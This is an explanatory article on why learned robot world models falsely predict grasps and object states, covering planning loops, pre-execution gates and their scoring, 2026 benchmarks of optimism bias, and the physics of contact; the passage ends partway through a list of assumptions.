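# False contact and object states in robot world models: reporting uncertainty and checking predictions before a robot acts

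## How a robot plans with a learned model, and what counts as a false prediction

A robot world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if a robot carries out a given action. Engineers use such models to test actions before the robot moves. This is useful because, as *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) points out, a failed attempt by a real robot may damage the hardware, the objects or the surroundings. But these tests are only as reliable as the model's predictions, and predictions about touching and grasping are easy to get wrong.

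Suppose a robot arm with a two-finger gripper is above a table with a cup on it. The policy, the program that proposes the robot's actions, receives a camera image and an instruction ("pick up the cup"). It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions such as lowering the gripper, closing the fingers and lifting. The world model receives the same image and the proposed chunk and predicts the result, such as the cup held in the air between the closed fingers. The system must then decide whether to run the motors. If the real fingers would miss the rim by two centimetres or tip the cup over, a robot that relies on the prediction will still carry out the actions.

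### What goes in and what comes out

People use the term "world model" for systems that are built very differently, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define it by function in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*. Under their definition, a world model must predict how the scene outside the robot changes over time, and the prediction must be relevant to what happens if the robot pushes, grasps or places something. A policy alone does not qualify, because it maps an image to an action and need not predict anything. Nor does a reward model, which scores how good a situation is for the task but does not predict how it will develop.

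Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, put the same idea as a probability. In slightly simplified notation, the model gives

p(z₁, …, zₙ | h, a₁, …, aₙ)

where h is everything the robot has observed so far, a₁ to aₙ are the proposed actions, and z₁ to zₙ are the states that follow them. A state z may be an image, a set of object positions or something more abstract.

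The model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) illustrates what these symbols stand for on a real arm. It receives video from a single camera, at 256 by 256 pixels and four frames a second, along with the gripper's current pose. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for how far the fingers open or close. To make a rollout, the model predicts the next state, then uses that prediction to predict the one after. It learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of a tabletop arm, which included successes and failures with no labels to tell them apart.

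Some world models predict video, so a person watching the output will see if a cup vanishes halfway through. Others predict latents. An encoder turns the camera image into a latent, a vector of numbers that keeps what matters for the task, and the model predicts only how those numbers change. Latents vary in size. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) compresses three camera views into 384 numbers. The model in *V-JEPA 2* keeps a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each, and the whole grid contains more numbers than the original image had colour values.

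On the same graphics card, planning one action took 16 seconds with the latent model and 4 minutes with Cosmos, a video generator, although the latent model tried ten times as many candidates. But the latent model's predictions are not images, so the researchers had to train a separate decoder to turn them into images before they could look at them. In one decoded rollout, the cup ended slightly lower than the real cup had.

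A predicted image or latent has no explicit entry for whether a finger is touching a cup, so a person or another program has to infer this from the prediction.

### Planning by trial in prediction

In the cup scene, the policy proposes actions and the world model only predicts their results. A robot can also use a world model to choose actions without a policy, usually through a search called the cross-entropy method. The goal is often an image, such as a photograph of the cup in the gripper.

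1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into latents.
2. The planner draws several hundred candidate action sequences at random from bell curves, one curve for each number in each action.
3. The world model rolls every candidate forward.
4. The planner scores each rollout by the distance between its last predicted latent and the goal latent.
5. It keeps the best few candidates, shifts and narrows the curves to fit them, and draws again.
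6. After a fixed number of rounds the robot executes the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new image, and the search starts over.

The score in *V-JEPA 2* is a plain sum of absolute differences,

E = Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − gᵢ|

with ẑ the predicted latent and g the goal latent, and the lowest E wins. That planner draws 800 candidates, refits to the best 10, runs 10 rounds and looks one action ahead. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses 300 candidates, keeps 10 and runs 15 rounds.

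Replanning after every action corrects many small mistakes. If the gripper has drifted to the left, the next image shows the drift and the next search can correct for it. Replanning helps much less once the fingers have touched the cup, because a new plan can't bring back a cup that has rolled off the table. The trials in *V-JEPA 2* are consistent with this. In two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each, the arm always reached a target position in free space, but it grasped the cup in only 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. The arm usually grasped the cup by putting one finger inside and pinching the rim, and a slightly inaccurate action missed the rim. Some misses may have had causes other than false predictions, since the search can also overlook a good action.

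However, search makes false predictions more dangerous, even when they are rare, because a planner that maximises predicted success tends to select rollouts where the model wrongly predicts success. With 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, the planner evaluates 8,000 rollouts before each action and favours those that end nearest the goal. If the model correctly predicts a miss for 7,999 of them and wrongly predicts a lifted cup for one, the planner ranks that one first.

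The error can also have little effect on the score. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a similar loop with a score that weights 256 image patches equally. A cup that covers eight patches supplies about 3% of the terms, so a rollout with the arm in the right place and the cup in the wrong place may score nearly as well as a true success.

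Besides planning, researchers use world models to evaluate policies without a robot and to generate training data, as *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes. A falsely predicted grasp does harm in these uses too, though more slowly, by making the evaluation wrong or the training data misleading.

### Three kinds of error

A hallucinated contact is a touch, grasp, slip or release that the world model predicts but that would not occur under the given action. A hallucinated state is a predicted object position, shape or presence that is physically impossible or would not follow from the given action. The two often occur together, as when a false grasp in one frame leads to a false cup position in the next. A hallucinated state can also occur without a hallucinated contact. For example, if the real finger would knock the cup over, the model may omit that contact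 and falsely predict that the cup stays standing.

For anyone who wants to catch these errors, it matters more whether the prediction could be true of any action at all.

An **impossible state** is one that no robot action could produce, such as a cup hanging in the air beside an open gripper, or a cup whose rim passes through a finger. Mei and colleagues report that video models produce objects that appear, disappear or deform in ways that violate the laws of physics.

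**A model can predict a possible state that the action would not cause.** For example, the fingers close beside the cup, but the model shows the cup rising with them. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a real robot trying to grasp fruit, then gave a world model the same starting image and actions. The real gripper missed, but the model showed a successful grasp. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced this error on purpose in a cup task on a real arm. They altered a working action sequence until it failed from the same starting point, for example by overshooting the approach, gripping too weakly, tilting the wrist or letting go too early. The model still predicted something that looked like success. A tendency to predict success for actions that fail is called an optimism bias.

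An **infeasible action** is a fault in the policy's proposal, before the world model has predicted anything. The proposed chunk of actions may send the gripper through a solid object or bend a joint past its limit. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this an action hallucination and show that more training data will not always remove it. Many current policies turn random noise into an action by a continuous function, so a small change in the noise makes a small change in the action. If a bottle stands in front of the cup, the arm can reach around it on the left or the right. A policy that sometimes goes left and sometimes goes right must also turn some of the noise in between into a path through the bottle. Soh and Lim prove that the probability of such an action is greater than zero. A policy can avoid it by giving up one of the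 routes, or by making a discrete choice of side before it generates the motion.

An infeasible action requires a different check from a false prediction. Software can compare the proposed path with the joint limits and known obstacles without using predicted video. A missed grasp passes this check because it is physically possible for the fingers to close on air. Soh and Lim use a wider term, plan hallucination, which covers both infeasible actions and physically valid ones that fail to reach the goal, such as a missed grasp. The worst case for the cup is that the policy proposes a grasp that will miss and the world model predicts that it will hold.

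### Why a plausible prediction can still be false

One safeguard is to test whether the prediction obeys physics, by checking that the cup keeps its shape, that something holds it up, and that solid objects don't overlap. This test catches the floating cup but not the missed cup, because it checks only whether the predicted state is physically possible, not whether the robot's action would produce it.

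The test C(z) equals 1 when the predicted state z breaks no physical rule. It does not take the proposed action into account. A cup held off the table between two closed fingers correctly gets C = 1, because a grasp two centimetres further over would have produced exactly that state. A test of the state alone therefore cannot reject a false prediction of a lift without also rejecting a true one.

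Wang, Cheng and colleagues build this difference into their terms. A model is plausible if its predictions keep the structure of the scene consistent over time. It is controllable if, in addition, its predictions change correctly with the action. For two actions a and a′ with different real effects, that requires

p(z | h, do(a)) ≠ p(z | h, do(a′))

where do(a) means that the robot is commanded to perform a. Being different is not enough, either: the difference has to match what real executions show. Somebody must therefore know, or find out, what the action really does.

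*V-JEPA 2* includes a small comparison of this kind. The researchers ran the same arm motion through their model twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. With the gripper open, the model correctly predicted that the cup would stay where it was. This is only one pair of rollouts, and the two cases are easy to tell apart. Distinguishing a gripper closed on the rim from one closed just beside it requires much finer discrimination.

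The two kinds of false prediction are less distinct in a moving sequence than in a single frame. If the gripper misses the cup by a wide margin, the model can show a lift only by sliding the cup sideways with nothing touching it or by moving the predicted gripper off the path the robot commanded. A test that follows the motion from frame to frame can detect either error. If the miss is only a few millimetres, or a finger blocks the camera's view of the rim, there may be no visible jump to detect.

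### The execution gate and how to score it

An execution gate is a check that must pass before a proposed action goes to the motors. Zheng and colleagues built one for grasps. It scans the policy's action chunk to find when the gripper will close, rolls a latent world model forward to half a second after that moment, and turns the predicted latent into a failure score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the robot stops before it touches the cup. The gate only passes or refuses the proposed action and does not look for a better one.

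A gate is hard to score because a stopped grasp normally leaves no record of how it would have ended. Zheng and colleagues therefore had the robot pause for five seconds with the gripper open and then finish the grasp anyway. Their 50 live attempts on a cup had the following results.

| | Grasp failed | Grasp succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gate said stop | 22 | 2 |
| Gate said go | 3 | 23 |
| Total | 25 | 25 |

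Recall is the share of real failures that the gate catches, here 22 of 25, or 88%. The false-abort rate is the share of good grasps that it stops, here 2 of 25, or 8%. Both figures are needed, because a gate that rejects everything has perfect recall. On one set of simulated tasks, a model that Xu and colleagues had retrained on failures came close to rejecting everything. It rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successful sequences as failures.

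Both rates depend on where the engineers set the threshold. A lower threshold can catch more failures but also stop more good grasps. AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cup trials give 25 × 25 = 625 such pairs, and the gate's AUROC of 0.960 means that it scored the failure higher in about 600 of them.

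A gate is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred grasps a failure probability of 0.3, about thirty of them should fail. A high AUROC does not guarantee calibration, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would change the stated probabilities but leave the AUROC the same. Xu and colleagues state that they do not assume their model's success value is a calibrated probability. Zheng and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each task, which was 0.487 for the cup and 0.022 for a box. At a score of 0.3, the robot would therefore close its fingers on the cup but not on the box.

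## How often current models get contact and outcomes wrong

The rate of hallucinated contact depends on the model, the task, how far ahead the model predicts and how many of the proposed actions would fail in reality. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure different parts of the problem. One replays recorded robot actions through the models, one feeds them actions designed to fail, and one runs policies inside the predictions. Replay gives the most direct evidence because each predicted grasp can be compared with a video of the real gripper following the same commands.

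### Replaying recorded actions

Duan and colleagues built WorldOracle from 335 recorded episodes, almost ten hours in all. People operated two types of robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, or did the tasks with their own hands. A policy controlled the robot in 60 further AgiBot episodes. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and pulling drawers. A human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains many attempts in a row. About 40% of these attempts fail, for example because the gripper closes on nothing, a towel drops or water spills. Without these failures, a model that showed success every time would score well.

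A model receives the first image and the whole recorded sequence of actions, then generates the episode with no further real images. The researchers score the generated video against the real one on four measures, each from 0 to 100.

**Physical state correctness** measures how well the predicted outcome of each attempt matches the real one. GPT-5.5, a vision-language model (a program that takes in images and answers in text), writes short statements about the last real frame of the attempt, for example that the banana is on the table. It then marks each statement true or false for the last predicted frame. The score is the share of statements marked true, averaged over attempts and then over episodes.

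**Interaction spatial alignment** covers where things are throughout the video. Software outlines the arm and the handled objects in the real frame, finds the matching image patches in the predicted frame and measures how far apart they are. The score for each outlined item is

A = 100 · q_d · q_c³

Here q_d falls from 1 at a displacement of 30 pixels to 0 at 150 pixels, and q_c, also between 0 and 1, measures confidence in the match. A fruit that the model places 90 pixels from its real position scores 50 if q_c is 1, but about 26 if q_c is 0.8.

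**Key interaction area fidelity** compares the appearance of the arm and objects inside the same outlines, so the score drops if a fruit is deformed but not if the background is blurred. **Multi-view action coherence** repeats the alignment test in three camera views, but only for the arm, because the objects often leave the hand cameras' view. The overall single-view score averages the first three measures.

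Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot. Before testing, they trained those five on 1,779 AgiBot episodes in which about 20% of attempts failed. Each cell below gives the score for the first 30 seconds, then for the full episode.

| Model | Physical correctness | Spatial alignment | Overall, single view |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.64 / 42.06 | 53.96 / 37.60 | 49.20 / 35.04 |
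| Ctrl-World | 51.15 / 38.31 | 57.08 / 29.44 | 49.59 / 30.40 |
| DreamDojo | 53.32 / 37.97 | 53.96 / 18.10 | 50.56 / 27.08 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.12 / 33.43 | 67.41 / 25.26 | 53.99 / 26.60 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.54 / 60.26 | 81.40 / 73.49 | 73.86 / 63.33 |

Every model gets worse as the rollout gets longer, but at different rates. Cosmos 3 has the second-best overall score over 30 seconds but loses half of it by the end of the episode, while GE-Sim 2.0 loses about a seventh of its score. Some of this decline comes from earlier errors that persist. If the model wrongly puts an apple in the bowl on the first attempt, the apple is in the wrong place for every later attempt.

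If a check before the robot acts only needs a prediction up to half a second after the gripper closes, that prediction is easier to make than a two-minute replay. GE-Sim 2.0 has an overall score of 86.1 over the first ten seconds.

GE-Sim 2.0 also had an advantage on this robot because its developers had pretrained it on the AgiBot G1, which looks and moves much like the G2. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds falls from 19.9 points on the G2 to 6.8 on the YAM. Liliang Chen and Nan Wang co-wrote both the benchmark and GE-Sim 2.0 papers, though Shenyuan Gao, the first author of DreamDojo, also worked on the benchmark.

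### Right arm, wrong object

Models score much higher on arm position than on object position. Over the first 30 seconds on the AgiBot, IRASim scores 78.8 for the arm and 29.1 for the objects, and Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 and 45.4. Duan and colleagues found this gap in every model, on both robots and with human hands.

We would expect this if the models follow commands well but predict contact badly. The commands largely determine where the arm goes. Whether the apple moves with the arm depends on whether the fingers are gripping it, which the commands don't indicate.

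In one drawer episode, the real robot closed all the drawers. The model's arm followed nearly the same path, and alignment around that moment scored 80.8, but the model showed the green drawer still open and scored 0 for the outcome. In a towel episode, by contrast, the model correctly showed the gripper holding the yellow towel, but alignment scored only 9.7 because the arm and towel had taken the wrong path.

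A model that predicts the arm's motion accurately may still predict outcomes less well than another model. In full episodes on the YAM, GE-Sim 2.0 beat Cosmos 3 on spatial alignment by 59.78 to 34.61 but lost on physical correctness by 49.37 to 62.85. When a policy controlled the AgiBot, IRASim scored 62.18 for physical correctness and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.03, although GE-Sim 2.0 was far ahead on alignment. That difference in physical correctness is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that better arm tracking improved contact predictions. Fruit picking, which requires precise contact with small objects, was the weakest task for GE-Sim 2.0 and for other models.

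### Why these scores are not error rates

GE-Sim 2.0's physical correctness score of 60.26 is based on statements about individual fruits, so it does not mean that the model predicts 60% of grasps correctly. GPT-5.5 writes a statement about every fruit whose state is clear, including fruit that the robot never touches. Suppose the real gripper reaches for one of three fruits on a table and misses, but the model shows that fruit in the gripper. The statements about the other two fruits are still true, so the model scores 67 even though it got the outcome of the grasp wrong. Carried-over errors, by contrast, lower the score.

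The score also combines failed and successful attempts, so it doesn't show how often a model predicted a grasp when the robot actually missed, which is the figure that matters most for a gate.

Duan and colleagues compared the four measures with human opinion by showing 119 people pairs of predictions, 128 pairs in total, beside the real video. The participants chose the better prediction in each pair, and their choices agreed with the measures in 88.1% to 93.2% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the scores rank models sensibly, but weaker evidence that a single true-or-false verdict from the judge is correct, because people can agree on which of two videos is better without agreeing on whether a finger is touching a cup.

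GPT-5.5 also marked every statement true when shown the real frames it had written them for. But all of those statements should have been true, so the check could not show whether GPT-5.5 accepts false ones. In another test, covering 40 events, the researchers replaced the final frame of an attempt with the final frame of the previous attempt and asked only about the state that had changed. Physical correctness fell by 67.9% on average. With a strict judge, it should have fallen close to zero, so GPT-5.5 probably accepts some outcomes that did not happen, and the published scores may be somewhat too high. RoboWM-Bench instead extracts actions from the generated video and replays them in a simulator.

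### Actions that ought to fail

Researchers can measure how often a model wrongly predicts success by testing it only on actions that fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with an action sequence that works and alters it in one of six ways: too little grip force, letting go too early, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist, or an approach that overshoots the object. Given the altered actions and the original starting image, a reliable model should predict failure.

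Their measure of optimism bias is the share of these altered sequences for which the model predicts success anyway:

OB = E[ Y(v̂⁻) | Y(v*⁻) = 0 ]

In this formula, v̂⁻ is the predicted video for the altered action, v*⁻ is what would actually happen, and Y is 1 if a video shows the task succeeding and 0 otherwise. OB is 0 if the model always keeps the failure and 1 if the model always replaces it with a success. The benchmark reports 1 − OB as a percentage. The table converts this back into bias for the six configurations that receive actions as numbers, as a robot's planner would supply them. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and "GR1" marks further training on data from the GR-1 humanoid robot.

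| Model | Task completion with working actions | Optimism bias with failing actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | 14.0% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | 92.0% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo, 14B | 18.0% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | 68.0% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | 54.0% | 84.6% |

Further training on the humanoid's data made the smaller DreamDojo much better at completing tasks, and also much more likely to miss a failure. The larger version was no safer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data in which nearly every attempt succeeds. They suggest that the model's prediction behaves like a product of two factors,

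p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a)

where the first factor depends only on the starting image o and the second also depends on the action a. Suppose the image of a gripper above a cup favours a lift over a miss by 19 to 1, because that is how such scenes usually ended in training. If the action favours a miss by 4 to 1, the product still favours the lift by almost 5 to 1. This is a hypothesis about the cause, and the benchmark scores alone don't prove it.

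The other six configurations receive the action as a sentence, and their bias ranges from 12.8% for Wan 2.1 to 69.2% for a text version of Cosmos-GR1. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because a sentence describing a slipping grasp already contains the outcome, which the model would have to predict if it were given only a gripper command that is slightly too weak.

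There are reasons not to take the percentages at face value. Almost all of them are whole multiples of 1/39, which suggests that each rests on about 39 test videos, so a difference of two or three points may come from a single video. The benchmark also has no recording of what the altered action really did. It assumes failure from basic physics, and if a slightly tilted wrist would in fact have held the object, a correct prediction counts as bias. (Xu and colleagues, by contrast, altered their cup actions until they failed on a real arm.)

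The two columns are also hard to reconcile. The 14B DreamDojo completes only 18% of tasks when the actions are good, yet it appears to succeed in 87.2% of cases when they are bad. The benchmark judges each column by a different procedure, and its description of optimism bias also includes rollouts that stay close in meaning to the successful baseline. It is therefore safer to read a high bias score as a sign that the damaging change to the action made little visible difference to the outcome. That is still a serious fault in a gate, because the model can't distinguish the good action from the bad one.

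The automated judges agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of held-out samples. Errors on up to 15% of samples could noticeably shift any of these scores, but they would not by themselves turn a low bias into one above 80%.

### How policies fail inside a model

Both benchmarks described so far use actions fixed in advance. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a policy that chooses each action based on the latest predicted image, so one false prediction can change every later action. The same policy also runs from the same starting scene in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real robot. The simulated part covers 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator and ten single-arm tasks in the LIBERO simulator. The real part covers two tasks on the G1 humanoid, sweeping trash and collecting clothes.

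The first of the benchmark's three tasks compares why runs fail in the model and in the reference. Human experts label each failed run as a planning failure, such as going for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as missing the grasp. The error is the difference in how often each type occurs, averaged over the two types. If a policy has 10% planning failures and 30% execution failures in the reference simulator but 5% and 55% in the model, the differences are 5 and 25 percentage points, and their average is 15.

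On RoboTwin, the models' average error ranged from 15.9 points for DW05 to 33.5 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. When Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator a second time and compared the two runs, the error was 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the models' error. The models did worse on LIBERO, with errors of 27.1 to 38.1 points. On the real humanoid, the best two were off by about 9 points and the worst by 23.6.

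The second task concerns the stage at which a run fails, and its errors can be traced to particular contacts. In a RoboTwin task where a robot arranges blocks by size, 66% of simulator runs with a policy called FastWAM failed at grasping the small block and 16% failed at placing a block. In DreamDojo's predictions, the figures were 6% and 46%. In most of the generated runs, the gripper got past a grasp that usually failed in the simulator, and the failures came later.

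Optimism bias is common, but models can also predict too many failures. In a LIBERO task that begins with picking up a can of soup, three policies failed at that grasp in 18%, 36% and 26% of reference runs, while DreamDojo predicted failure rates of 100%, 100% and 98%. A gate built on such a model would stop almost every good grasp.

### Small changes that make a policy fail

The third task concerns the point at which a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for pairs of neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs in each simulator, ran the policy ten more times at each condition to re-estimate its success rate, and then ran it ten times in each world model.

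In one pair, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° lowers one policy's success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted that the rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The seven models understated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%) across 60 RoboTwin pairs. These comparisons are not independent, because every model was tested on the same pairs. The imbalance is partly due to how the pairs were selected, because researchers picked them for their large changes and no model can overstate a drop from 100% to 0%. But that limit cannot explain why the models also often got the direction of the change wrong. The best model for each kind of change identified the less reliable condition in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. A second set of simulator runs did so in 95% to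 100% of cases.

A model can understate a change in success rate even when its predictions are too pessimistic. In a LIBERO task, turning a book from 40° to 50° lowered the actual success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles.

This insensitivity is a problem in either direction for a robot that must decide whether to act. A gate is most useful where a difference of a few centimetres or degrees determines whether a grasp works.

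### Ranking policies

WorldEval and GigaWorld-1 report more favorable results, finding that world models can rank policies usefully. A model need not be right about each grasp to help an engineer who only wants to know which of five versions of a policy to try first on the real robot. Zhang and colleagues describe the agreement with real robots in two other studies, Interactive World Simulator and RoboWorld, as encouraging.

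A model can rank policies correctly even when its individual predictions have large errors. Suppose policy A actually succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 50%, and the model predicts 90% and 70%. It overestimates both but puts them in the right order. Ranking works as long as the model's errors affect all the policies in roughly the same way.

For each RoboTwin task, WorldFailBench calculated the correlation between five policies' success rates in the world model and in the simulator, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It did the same for how often the policies failed at each stage.

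| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of the simulator | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 |

DW05 would help an engineer somewhat in choosing a policy, while DreamDojo would on average be slightly misleading. Three of the five policies are the same policy trained on different amounts of data, which may make them harder to tell apart than the policies in other studies. Still, they were very easy to tell apart in the second simulator run. An engineer therefore shouldn't assume that the favourable results elsewhere carry over to a new model or set of tasks without checking against real runs.

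Even DW05, which predicts success rates best, has almost no correlation with the simulator on where the policies fail. It can estimate roughly how often a policy succeeds while misidentifying what goes wrong.

### Why a correct average does not vouch for one grasp

A success rate is an average, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Over N attempts,

predicted success rate − real success rate = (F₊ − F₋) / N

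where F₊ is the number of failures that the model predicts as successes and F₋ is the number of successes that it predicts as failures. If the two rates are equal, all that follows is that F₊ equals F₋. Both could be zero, and both could be large.

In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 cup grasps hold and 40 miss. Three models each predict 60 successes, so all three get the success rate right.

| | Misses it predicts (of 40) | Good grasps it wrongly predicts will miss (of 60) | Correct predictions (of 100) |
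|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every outcome | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Guesses at the right rate | 16 | 24 | 52 |
| Is wrong as often as possible | 0 | 40 | 20 |

Used as a gate, the first model has 100% recall and no false aborts. The guessing model has 40% recall and a 40% false-abort rate, so it stops good and bad grasps equally often. The last model lets every miss through and stops two thirds of the good grasps.

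The guessing model could even rank policies perfectly. If it predicted success at random 80% of the time for policy A and 50% of the time for policy B, and those were the true success rates, it would match both averages, but its AUROC within each policy would still be only 0.5.

A world model that ranks policies well can help engineers decide which policies to test first. To justify letting the model approve a particular grasp, engineers need the predicted and real outcomes of individual attempts, such as the 50 live cup grasps that Zheng and colleagues let run to the end. Of the three benchmarks, WorldOracle comes closest to providing this evidence because it pairs each attempt with its real result, but it publishes averaged scores rather than recall and false-abort rates.

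## Why contact turns small prediction errors into impossible states

During contact, a small change in an object's state often causes an abrupt change in what happens next. In WorldFailBench, for example, turning a bottle slightly made a reliable policy fail. The physical rules behind these jumps are short, but neural networks have trouble learning them. A small prediction error near a jump can place a predicted cup where no real cup could be.

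### The rules of contact and friction

Let φ be the gap between a finger and the cup, and N the force with which they press on each other. For rigid objects,

φ ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, φ · N = 0

The gap can't be negative, because solid objects don't overlap. The force can't be negative either, because a dry finger can push the cup but not pull it. Since the product is zero, no force acts across a gap. Many of the simulators that roboticists use approximate these conditions, as Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, point out. They add a limit on the friction force F:

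F ≤ μN

The friction coefficient μ depends on the two surfaces. Friction takes whatever value stops them from sliding, up to the limit. Once they slide, it stays at the limit.

A false prediction can break any of these rules. If a finger sinks into the wall of a cup, the gap is negative. If the cup rises beside an open gripper, a force must be acting across a gap. If the cup stays in a grip too weak to hold it, the prediction breaks the friction limit but looks normal in a camera image, which doesn't show forces.

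Two fingers squeeze a 0.2 kg cup from opposite sides, with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The cup weighs 0.2 × 9.81 = 1.96 newtons. Each finger can support at most half its squeezing force, so each must press with at least 1.96 newtons to hold the cup up. The cup stays still at 2.1 newtons, but at 1.9 newtons friction is 0.06 newtons short of the weight, and the cup slides about 4 cm in the first half second and then drops out. The difference between the two grips is roughly the weight of a 20-gram object. The required force also depends on how the arm moves. If the arm accelerates upwards at 1 m/s², each finger needs 2.16 newtons, so the 2.1 newton grip fails too.

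Small differences in position matter as much as small differences in force. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a block that lands on one corner and tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is. *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) reports that fine details of the colliding surfaces also have a strong influence. A slight error in the estimated state can therefore lead to a large error in the predicted path.

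### Why networks smooth over a jump

Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate the problem using a single falling point. It starts one metre above the ground, and a network must predict its velocity one second later from its initial velocity. If the point starts upwards at slightly more than 3.9 m/s, it is still in the air after a second and is falling at about 5.9 m/s. If it starts slightly slower, it has already hit the ground and stopped. Their network, trained on 20 noisy examples, fitted a slope where the velocity should jump, and predicted positions well below the ground.

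A standard network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump. It could still change very steeply, but 20 noisy points don't require it to, and common training methods tend to produce the smoothest curve that fits the data.

Parmar and colleagues measured how much this worsens predictions. They simulated a 10 cm cube tumbling onto the ground and varied only the contact stiffness, which is how strongly the surfaces resist being pressed together. The cube sank up to 40 mm into the ground at the softest setting and up to 12 mm at the hardest. They tuned a network separately for each setting. For comparison, they ran the exact simulator from the same slightly noisy measurements, since even a perfect model makes errors if its starting point is slightly wrong.

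On the hardest setting, this unavoidable error accounted for only about half of the network's one-step error on its training data. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 tosses reduced the gap between training and test error more than a hundredfold with softer contact, but less than tenfold with hard contact. Over 50-step rollouts, which cover a third of a second, networks trained on 5,000 tosses with hard contact still did worse than networks trained on 50 tosses with soft contact.

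The hundredfold gap comes from a simulated cube, with no robot or camera, so it is not an estimate for robot world models. But real contact is even stiffer, since a real cube doesn't visibly sink into the table.

Pfrommer and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. They tossed an acrylic cube onto a wooden surface and kept 570 recordings. In an ordinary network's rollouts, the cube sank into the surface by more than 20% of its width on average, and extra training tosses barely helped. Their alternative learns the gap between the cube and the ground as a smooth function, then calculates the forces from the contact rules, which produce the jump so the network doesn't have to learn it. In the simpler of their two versions, the cube sank by just under 2% of its width on average.

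Networks can learn to predict contact without built-in contact rules, although these results once seemed to suggest otherwise. Allen, Guevara and colleagues showed this in *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics* (2023), using graph networks, which represent a scene as a set of points and calculate how neighbouring points affect each other. After training on only 8 to 16 tosses, networks with no contact-specific assumptions predicted real cube tosses more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) builds on this finding, using a graph network to model the ground contact of a robot built from rods and cables.

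So models can learn rigid contact, and the choice of representation makes a large difference. It is less clear how much this helps a model that predicts video or latents, because the cube experiments track an object's position and orientation directly, while a video model has to infer from pixels where the cup ends and the finger begins.

### When the best guess is impossible

Smoothing is one way to get an impossible state. Another is to average over outcomes that the model can't tell apart. Suppose that in 70% of the situations that look like the present one, the cup rises 10 cm with the gripper, and in the other 30% it stays on the table. If training minimises squared error, a predicted height h has an expected cost of

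0.7(10 − h)² + 0.3h²

The mean squared error is lowest at h = 7 cm, where it is 21, compared with 30 at 10 cm and 70 at 0. Training therefore favours predicting a height where the cup never ends up. The predicted cup hangs 7 cm above the table, 3 cm below where the fingers would be holding it.

Changing the loss function can remove the floating cup without fixing the prediction. With absolute error, the best single prediction is 10 cm, which has an average error of 3 cm, compared with 4.2 cm for a prediction of 7 cm. The predicted state is now possible, but the model predicts a successful lift every time, including the 30% of cases where the grasp fails. The model would have this optimism bias even if it had fitted its training data perfectly.

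The impossible state also depends on what the model averages. Averaging positions produces a floating cup, while averaging pixels produces two faint cups, one at each height, with the upper one less faint. Averaging two latents may not produce a recognisable scene.

### Sampling one outcome at a time

Generative models such as diffusion and flow-matching models avoid plain averaging. They turn random noise into one complete outcome, and different noise can give a different one. Ideally, 70% of the samples would show the cup in the gripper, 30% would show it on the table, and none would show anything in between.

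The proof by Soh and Lim about robot actions, in which an arm can pass a bottle on the left or the right, gives a reason to expect some samples in between. It rests on three assumptions:

- The noise comes from a connected region, and every part of that region has some probability. Ordinary Gaussian noise satisfies this.
- The model turns noise into an action by a continuous function.
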